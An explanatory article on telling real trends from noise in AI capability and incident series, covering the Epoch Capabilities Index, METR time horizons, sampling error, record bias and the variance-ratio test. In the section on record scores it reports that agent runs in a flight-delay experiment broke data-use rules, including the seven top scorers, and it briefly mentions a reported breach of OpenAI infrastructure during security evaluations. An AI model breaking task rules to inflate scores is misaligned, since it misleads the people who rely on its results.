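# Telling real trends from noise in AI capability and incident data

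## What a trend is and what counts as noise

Researchers track AI progress and harm through a few data series: capability scores, incident counts, and the computing power used in training. People look to these series for signs that progress has sped up or stalled, or that incidents are surging. Testing such claims statistically is hard because the series are short (often a dozen or so models), the dates are irregular, and every point has its own measurement error.

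In a typical case from November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability built from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, had earlier fitted a straight line to the 13 record-setting models released between September 2024 and June 2026. On that line, a record-setter released the same week as Fable 5.2 should score about 168. The 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next record-setter's score nine times in ten if the line still holds, ran from roughly 164 to 174, so the new score was at the very top of the range.

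Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but added that it was "just one data point". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), was more confident about the wider question. Mowshowitz was discussing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and concluded from it that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted allowed several interpretations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, interprets the public scores as showing that OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic did the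 same in late 2025, but that the field as a whole did not speed up twice.

### Series, slopes and doubling times

A time series is a list of dated measurements, and its slope is the average change per unit of time. Epoch AI estimates the ECI's slope at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

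A log scale works better for quantities that grow by multiplication. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten to twenty. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

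Whether a new point is "on trend" depends on which past period the trend line is drawn through. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* in December that an unreleased Anthropic model had scored 186.3 on the AECI, the company's own version of the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The AECI relies largely on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones. One reader extended the pace between two recent Anthropic models and replied that the new score was on trend. Another called the latest internal gain "an extremely dramatic leap", and in the same sentence described it as keeping up an already accelerated pace. The two readers disagree mainly about which past period to compare the score with.

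### What the main series measure

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. To address this, Epoch AI's ECI gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, linked by an S-shaped curve. When capability is far below difficulty, the expected score is at the level of guessing. When it is far above, the score is near 100%. In between, the slope sets how fast the score climbs. Fitting all the curves together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary; Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Each score is an estimate with its own error. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

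The time horizon measures an AI model's capability by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from a second to about 30 hours. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length and found the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The method works less well for later models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November 2026, adding tasks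 that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

An incident count is the number of harmful or nearly harmful events involving AI, per month or year, that somebody reported and somebody else accepted into a list. It depends on how much harm occurs, how much people use AI, and how diligently they report. The count for a given month also depends on whether the list dates events by when they happened or when they were reported. For example, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to a brief OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own infrastructure during security evaluations on July 19. A list that uses event dates would count the breach in July, even if the report came out in a later month.

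Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures an input to progress, while the ECI and the time horizon measure results. Companies seldom publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it, and their estimates can be far off. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

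### Two models of a trend

The simplest model is a fixed line with temporary deviations around it, which statisticians call a deterministic trend:

y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

Here y(t) is the value at time t, a is the starting level, b is the slope, and e(t) is the deviation from the line at time t. A deviation may last a few periods, but the series then returns to the line.

The other model is a random walk with drift:

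y(t) = y(t−1) + b + u(t)

Each value equals the previous value plus the average gain b and a random shock u(t). Because each value builds on the one before, every shock changes the level permanently, and the series has no fixed line to return to.

Both stories are plausible for AI. If a model scores well because the benchmarks happened to suit it, the luck belongs in e(t), because it will not carry over to the next model. If a laboratory finds a better training method, the improvement belongs in u(t), because the laboratory will use the method again and others will copy it.

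In the invented example below, both models start at 150, with a gain of 3 per period and a surprise of +8 in period 2. In the deterministic case, half of the deviation carries over from each period to the next.

| Period | No shock | Deterministic trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 153 | 153 | 153 |
| 2 | 156 | 164 | 164 |
| 3 | 159 | 163 | 167 |
| 4 | 162 | 164 | 170 |
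| 5 | 165 | 166 | 173 |

Someone who started watching the deterministic series in period 2 would see 164, 163, 164 and probably report a plateau, even though the underlying slope never changed.

The choice between a deterministic trend and a random walk also changes forecasts. Extended to November 2027, the ECI line reaches about 182. If Fable 5.2's six extra points are lasting, the best guess is 188, a difference of about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's prediction band is based on a deterministic trend, since it comes from a straight-line fit with independent scatter around the line. It widens slowly, from 8 points in June 2026 to about 10 at the start of 2027. A random walk's band would start from the latest score, and the part of its width that comes from shocks would grow with the square root of the number of steps ahead. A score that looks remarkable against Epoch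 AI's band may therefore be ordinary for a random walk. The variance ratio, which compares changes over long and short intervals, can help tell the two models apart.

### Outliers, level shifts and slope changes

An outlier is a single point away from the trend line, and the points after it return to the line. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which the series grows at its old rate from a new level. A slope change is a change in the growth rate, so the gap between the series and its old trend line keeps widening.

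Suppose Fable 5.2 is six points above the trend line and two more models set records six and twelve months later. If Fable 5.2's score was an outlier, the later models will land on the old line. If it marked a level shift, both will land six points above it. If the rate of progress has doubled to 28 points a year, they will land about 13 and then 20 points above it. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is consistent with all three cases, because a single score can determine at most one unknown and there are at least two here, the size of any jump and the new slope. Measurement error makes even the size of the jump uncertain.

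The three patterns also tend to have different causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered possible explanations for an earlier high score, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The score might be a fluke, which would make it an outlier. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would look like a level shift because it brings later progress forward but cannot continue at that rate. Or AI might be learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or speeding up the researchers, either of which would change the slope. Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible but ruled out none. One proposed check was whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

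In a random walk, every shock u(t) is a small level shift, so level shifts are noise and only a change in b counts as a change in the trend.

Extra data points narrow the choice of trend line only slowly. dprkay redrew METR's graph of the AECI with several different trend lines and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. dprkay also listed "just noise" as a possibility, given how wide the error bars were.

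*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a much larger claimed change, in figures that OpenAI published for 13 models on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With a breakpoint in February 2026, the yearly fall in log-perplexity goes from about 0.022 to about 0.156, a slope ratio of 7.1. That is harder to attribute to scatter than a ratio of 1.63, but the new slope is based on only the few models released since February.

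### P-values, false positives and power

Suppose we want to know whether a score is rising faster than before. It had been gaining an average of 3.5 points a quarter, or 14 a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points in the quarterly gains. Over the next four quarters, the average gain is 5.0 points. We assume that the long-run average and standard deviation are known and that the quarterly gains follow a bell curve. Real analysts have to estimate both figures, which makes the conclusions below somewhat less certain.

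Averaging four quarters halves the standard deviation to 1 point, so the average is 1.5 standard deviations above the old rate. If nothing has changed, the probability of an average at least that high is about 0.07. This probability is called the p-value. People often confuse it with the probability that nothing has changed, which also depends on how likely a change was to begin with.

A test needs a cut-off chosen in advance. At the usual 0.05 level, the analyst reports a speed-up whenever the four-quarter average exceeds about 5.1. If the true rate is still 3.5, this happens 5% of the time, which is the false positive rate. Power is how often the test detects a real change of a given size. The four-quarter test has 97% power if the rate has doubled to 7, and 54% if it has risen by half, to 5.25. With only one quarter of data, the power is 54% for a doubling and 22% for a rise by half.

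A failure to find a statistically significant change can be very weak evidence that nothing changed. Bogaart and colleagues report some evidence that growth in new AI computing capacity has been slowing since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could explain it. A real slowdown remains possible. The assumptions behind claims of high statistical power also need checking. Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months in simulated data, but the simulated acceleration began at a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more continuous.

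Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of a 90% band, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. That would be moderately strong evidence if somebody had picked the model in advance, but people check every record against the trend line and talk about the ones that stick out. If ten consecutive record-setters came from an unchanged trend, with independent deviations, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would land above the band.

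### Chance variation and systematic error

Everything so far concerns chance variation, which halves when the number of independent measurements quadruples. Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so more measurements of the same kind don't remove it. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 involves both. Cotra points out that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for long tasks were more often guesses. Adding very long tasks would fix the first problem, but if the guesses run high, adding more tasks with guessed times won't fix the second.

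A constant systematic error has little effect on an estimated growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, so the measured horizon depends heavily on whose time one counts. On a log scale, though, a constant factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the estimated doubling time is still correct. The error does change the estimated date at which models reach a given level. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or almost two years at seven months each.

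An error that grows over time is more serious because it can be mistaken for a trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google found in real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implies. The extrapolation may account for some of the gap, because it converts one measure into another beyond the range where anybody has checked the conversion. But if benchmark scores really are rising faster than performance at work, part of their slope is an artifact of the benchmarks, and another year of scores from the same tests would narrow the error bars without correcting the slope.

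## How noise enters capability scores and frontier curves

### Sampling error in a single score

Suppose a model has the same chance p of answering each of n questions correctly. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The average result is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). The variances of independent results add, so the total number of right answers has variance np(1−p). Dividing the total by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, a typical distance between the score and p:

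standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 60%. A comparison between two models includes the errors of both. If each model answers its own set of 100 questions, the gap between them has to reach about 14 points to be significant at the 0.05 level, or 4.4 points with 1,000 questions each.

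The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it can understate the error when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is about what roughly 1,000 independent questions would give.

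Asking each question several times also reduces the variance of a score, but only the part that arises because a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging K attempts per question divides that part by K. The rest arises because questions differ in difficulty, so another set of questions would have given another score. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per question halve the total variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it.

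Noise from the choice of questions, which repeated runs can't remove, matters less for trends than it seems to, because successive models usually take the same test. If the questions happen to be easy, they are easy for every model, so much of the effect cancels when we subtract one score from another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates this for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If two models' scores are treated as unrelated, the gap between them has to reach 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Differences between models can therefore be much more certain than the scores themselves. Readers who have only the published totals can't compare models question by question, so they have to use the wider margin.

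### Identical runs of agents

Most of the tests that matter for recent models involve agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Small differences early in a run can send an agent down a different path. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero didn't eliminate the variation. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points and come from a single run of each system.

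The spread between repeated runs also understates the total error. One of the agents solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, but the formula above gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same in all ten runs. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, an agent test with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on repeated runs alone.

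On a single long task, the variation can be far larger. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one task's score ranged from 0 to 0.68 across runs of the same model, even though the software started in an identical state each time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of a coding agent with a model, running each pairing 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings differed by only 0.0095. In comparisons of two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. A larger model beat a smaller one from the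 same family by 0.0091 on average, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons of one run each, so the single run that a company or tester publishes can fail to show a real improvement.

### How wide METR's intervals are

METR gives each model six to eight attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR explains how it calculates the interval around h. There are about 80 families of similar tasks. A program draws families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons fitted over many such draws. This accounts for the clustering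 that Miller describes, because similar tasks enter or drop out together.

The intervals are wide for the best models because few tasks are long enough to challenge them and because the fitted curves are shallow. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. On a curve that shallow, changing the success rate by ten percentage points changes the 50% horizon by a factor of two. The suite had no task over 30 hours, so the results barely constrained the horizon from above, and the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours.

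Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty in time horizon estimates for a while. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the old suite, METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was eleven times the lower end. On the new suite, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists nearly the same horizon with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a ratio of about four. But Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and its ratio was about twelve. By the end of February, models had nearly saturated the new suite, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

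These intervals cover the choice of tasks but not the choice of model for the data. METR had been using a fitting method that flattened the curves slightly, and correcting this in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The March note covers other choices that would have been just as reasonable:

- The fitted curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, which can only make a model look better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper. Alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
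- Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes mostly from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Human completion times are themselves noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Tasks at the top of the list are there partly because somebody overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

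Most of these changes are downward, and nearly all fall within the published interval. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in human times than any single horizon is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. As with the contractors' slower completion times, a constant factor doesn't affect the slope, but an error that grows with task length does. Most of the longest tasks have no measured human time, and METR acknowledges in its January note that systematically misjudging their length could distort the apparent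 acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a related bias that can't be tested with the available data.

The old suite stopped being usable for the newest models in the spring of 2026. Since May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has had a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable". In June, METR tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the range again by adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) passes on a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months, compared with roughly four months on the earlier chart. That difference is only 10%, and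 the tasks changed too, so it isn't evidence of a speed-up. Results were much weaker on the update's tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. A horizon from checkable tasks doesn't cover that kind of work, even if its interval is narrow.

### When the hardware changes

Noise can also come from the machines that run a test. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model must make a small language model train faster, and its score is the original training time divided by the improved time. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that earlier runs used whatever type of processor the cloud service assigned, and that the measured speed-up varied with the processor. In June 2026, the company reran the test on a single processor type, with about 30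 trials per model.

| Model | Published speed-up | Rerun on fixed hardware | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +45.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× | |

Anthropic points out that rapid improvement over the past year appears whether or not the hardware is held fixed. The pattern within that year, however, depends on the hardware. Someone who added the new Mythos 5 result to the old published results for its predecessors, Opus 4.6 and then Mythos Preview, would find gains of 41% and then 64%, and might report an acceleration. On fixed hardware, the gains are 98% and then 14%. Repeating the old runs on the old machines might not have exposed the problem, and a confidence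 interval based on those runs would not have accounted for the effect of changing hardware.

In the rerun, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged only 32.64×, far below its predecessor Opus 4.7. Its transcripts show that it usually stopped after one round of further improvements, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so the low average reflects early stopping more than limited capability.

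### Record scores and luck

Charts of AI progress often show only the frontier series, the models that beat every earlier score when they came out. Such a series can never fall, and it rises even when nothing is improving. Imagine 100 scores drawn at random from one unchanging distribution. Each of the first k scores is equally likely to be the highest of them, so the k-th score sets a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records, counting the first score, is

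1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

A chart of those five or so records would look like steady progress, but the next 100 draws would add only 0.7 records on average. Pure chance produces a frontier that climbs quickly and then flattens. It can explain a good part of the early rise on a new benchmark, but not a frontier that keeps climbing at 14 ECI points a year.

Successive record improvements on real benchmarks also get smaller. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. They measured each improvement on a scale that corrects for the crowding of scores near 0% and 100%. In their fitted model, the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter as large as the first. Shrinking gains on a single benchmark are therefore normal and provide little evidence about whether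 the field is slowing down.

Luck also raises the frontier. A model can set the record because it is better or because its measurement error happened to be positive. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 150 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten will score 153 on average. With 40 such models, the highest will average more than 154. If the number of models and the size of the errors stay constant, this bias raises the whole frontier without changing its slope. If companies release more models each year, or test them on fewer questions, the bias grows and adds to the slope. A lucky record also makes progress in the following months look slow, since a slightly better model may fail to beat it.

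Luck can affect a score before anyone publishes it. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, but 52.9% when one success in five attempts was enough. A chart that mixes the two ways of counting will show jumps that have nothing to do with the models. Selecting the best scores can also favour rule-breaking. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs in the main study broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing the ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the spread between the averages, so the rule-breaking would have distorted a chart of record scores much more than a chart of averages.

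### Release dates and revised scores

A company's choice of release date affects where a model lands on the chart. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 14 points a year. Releasing every two months gives steps of 2.3 points, and releasing every six months gives steps of 7. The larger steps are not evidence of faster progress, so it makes more sense to compare a new model with the trend line at its release date than with the previous model. Release timing still adds noise to this comparison. If the company holds a model back for two months of safety testing, its score lands 2.3 points below the line, and if a competitor's launch makes the company hurry, the next score may land above it. Together, the two scores can look like a slowdown followed by a recovery.

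Gaps in the record have a similar effect. METR doesn't measure every important model, and it warns on its results page against treating the list as complete. In spring 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If one of the missing models would have set a record, the chart shows its gain and the next model's as a single jump. Counting variants as separate releases causes the opposite problem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ in their safeguards, so plotting both would add a point without adding information about the pace of progress.

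Scores already on a chart can also change. When new models take an old benchmark, or a new benchmark enters an index such as the ECI, the estimated difficulties of the benchmarks shift, and so do the scores of models released years ago. Anthropic refits all scores with every AECI update and notes that the new values don't exactly match the old ones, although the shifts are well within the error bars. In June, Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with error bars from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic calculated this range by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

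A chart should therefore take all its scores from the same version of the index. Subtracting the June score of Mythos 5 from the 179.4 that Fable 5.2 received in the autumn would mix the real gain with the effects of the refits in between. A revision can even change the slope if it affects recent models more than old ones, as METR's correction in March did. A 20% cut in the latest horizons is equivalent to about five or six weeks of progress when horizons double every four months. This hardly matters over a long series, but an apparent acceleration in the last half-year might depend on those weeks. Similar revisions could change Anthropic's slope ratios, which it computes from frontier models only.

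### The vertical scale

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress appears to accelerate would depend on what the vertical axis shows. In the invented example below, a capability index rises by 14 points a year, and the time horizon doubles every four months, or once for every 4.7 index points. The last column gives the score on a single benchmark of medium difficulty, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI.

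| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | 12% |
| 1 | 154 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 168 | 64 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 182 | 512 hours | 98% |

All three columns follow the same models. The index rises steadily. The time horizon grows by 7 hours in the first year, 56 in the second and 448 in the third, which looks like a sharp acceleration. The benchmark score gains 38 points, 38 points and then 10, which looks like a stall. Whenever the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the index, a straight line in the index is an exponential curve in hours.

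There is a good argument that none of the columns gives the real rate of progress. Tests can establish that one model is better than another, but it is harder to say by how much, because that depends on how far apart we place the scores. The distances in an index like the ECI come from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve might fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Hours are at least a real unit, but equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that they were. Difficulty barely increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes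 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a series of models improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, and then progress would appear to slow down.

The tests also change along with the models. Benchmark builders aim for tasks that current models fail and the next ones might pass. Many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, just as companies introduced models trained for that kind of work. If those tests separate strong models more finely than the older ones did, part of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the tests. METR's suite also mixes sources, since its shortest tasks come from a different collection than the longer ones. Differences between tests could therefore change the slope of both the ECI and the time horizon, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent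 measurements would be.

A scale doesn't have to be natural to reveal a change, as long as it stays fixed. Suppose models gained 14 points a year for several years and then 28 a year, on the same benchmarks and with the same difficulty estimates. We could straighten the line by compressing the scores above the bend, but we would have to do the same for every company's models. If the bend is an artefact of the scale, each company should seem to speed up when it reaches that score, whenever that is. If the pace of research changed instead, companies with different scores could speed up at the same date. nostalgebraist reads the public data as showing that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Those dates alone don't settle whether the bend is an artefact, because a company that is behind would reach the critical score later. If the two companies' lines bent at clearly different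 scores, that would be evidence against an artefact.

I find the reply a convincing defence of claims that something changed, but a much less convincing defence of claims about how much it changed.

The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the scale used. If the index and the horizon are linked as in the table, doubling the yearly gain in index points halves the horizon's doubling time, from four months to two. The horizon's yearly gain in hours was never constant, so there is no single earlier rate to double.

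## The variance-ratio test on capability series

Anyone who claims that progress has sped up or stalled needs to know how far a series can wander while its underlying pace stays constant. A random walk with drift can wander much further than a series scattered around a fixed trend line, because each shock permanently shifts its level. A few positive shocks in a row can therefore look like a spurt. A test compares the data with a null model, which describes how the data would behave if the underlying pace had not changed. The random walk is the more demanding null model because it produces more spurts and plateaus by chance, which makes a real change harder to detect.

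### Lines fitted to random walks

A line fitted to a random walk often looks like a real trend even when the drift is zero. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) showed that regressing a driftless random walk on time gives an R² (the share of the variation the line explains) of about 0.44, whatever the series' length. The usual significance test assumes that deviations from the line are independent, which a random walk violates. Under that test, an R² of 0.44 puts the slope 4.2 standard errors from zero with 24 points and 8.8 with 100, so the false trend looks more convincing as the series gets longer.

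Subtracting the fitted line doesn't help, because what remains of a random walk appears to move in cycles. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, found that the strongest cycle has a period of 0.83 times the length of the series. In two years of monthly scores, that would be a 20-month swing above and below the line, which is easy to mistake for a boom and a slump. Two unrelated random walks also tend to look correlated after the line is subtracted from each, so similar bends in two capability charts are weaker evidence of a connection than they seem.

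The ECI frontier has a positive drift, but the precision of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. An ordinary straight line fitted to the 13 record-setters from September 2024 to June 2026 rises by 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6. If the same scores follow a random walk with drift, the best estimate of the drift uses only the first and last scores, because those in between cancel out. The frontier gained 25.84 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year, with a standard error of about 3.5 and a 95% interval from 7 to 23. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy in 51 years of data on cities, where assuming independent deviations made the standard error of a slope 6.4 times too small.

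### Deriving the ratio

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, built a test on a simple property of random walks. The variances of independent shocks add, so a change over two periods has twice the variance of a change over one, and a change over q periods has q times the variance. The variance ratio checks this:

VR(q) = variance of changes over q periods / (q × variance of changes over one period)

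For a random walk, the ratio is 1. Drift doesn't affect the ratio, because a constant gain per period adds the same amount to every change and so doesn't alter the variance.

To see what moves the ratio away from 1, let σ² be the variance of a one-period change and ρ(k) the correlation between changes k periods apart. The variance of a sum of q changes contains each variance once and the covariance of each pair twice. Among q consecutive changes, q−1 pairs are one period apart, q−2 pairs are two periods apart, and so on. The variance of the sum is therefore

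qσ² + 2σ²[(q−1)ρ(1) + (q−2)ρ(2) + … + ρ(q−1)]

Dividing by qσ² gives

VR(q) = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/q) ρ(k), with k running from 1 to q−1

For two periods, this is just 1 + ρ(1). For four, it is 1 + 1.5ρ(1) + ρ(2) + 0.5ρ(3).

A ratio below 1 means that changes tend to reverse. *The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026), a study of share prices, gives the example of a VR(2) of 0.919, where two-day changes have 8.1% less variance than a random walk implies. A deterministic trend with independent deviations is an extreme case. A change over q periods then contains only two deviations, one at each end, so its variance doesn't grow with q. The ratio is 1/q, or 0.5 for two periods and 0.25 for four.

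A ratio above 1 means that large gains tend to follow large gains. This could happen if laboratories take several releases to get the full benefit of a new training method. A change in the drift partway through the series also raises the ratio, since most gains are then below the overall average on one side of the change and above it on the other.

### How far from 1 is significant

The standard error follows from the formula with correlations. In a random walk with T steps, each estimated ρ(k) has a variance of about 1/T, and the estimates for different k are nearly independent. The variance of VR(q) is therefore the sum of the squared weights divided by T, or 4 Σ (1 − k/q)² / T. Adding up the squares gives Lo and MacKinlay's result:

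standard error of VR(q) = √(2(2q−1)(q−1) / (3qT))

For two periods, this reduces to 1/√T. The ratio differs significantly from 1 at the 0.05 level only if it falls outside the ranges below.

| Steps | VR(2) | VR(4) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.43 to 1.57 | 0 to 2.06 |
| 24 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.25 to 1.75 |
| 60 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.53 to 1.47 |
| 1,216 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.89 to 1.11 |

The last row uses the size of Lo and MacKinlay's sample, 1,216 weeks of American share prices. In one of their indexes, successive weekly changes had a correlation of 0.30, so VR(2) was about 1.30, more than ten standard errors above 1. With 24 steps, the same ratio would not be statistically significant. With 12 steps, VR(4) can't be significantly below 1, because it would have to be negative, and a ratio of variances can't be.

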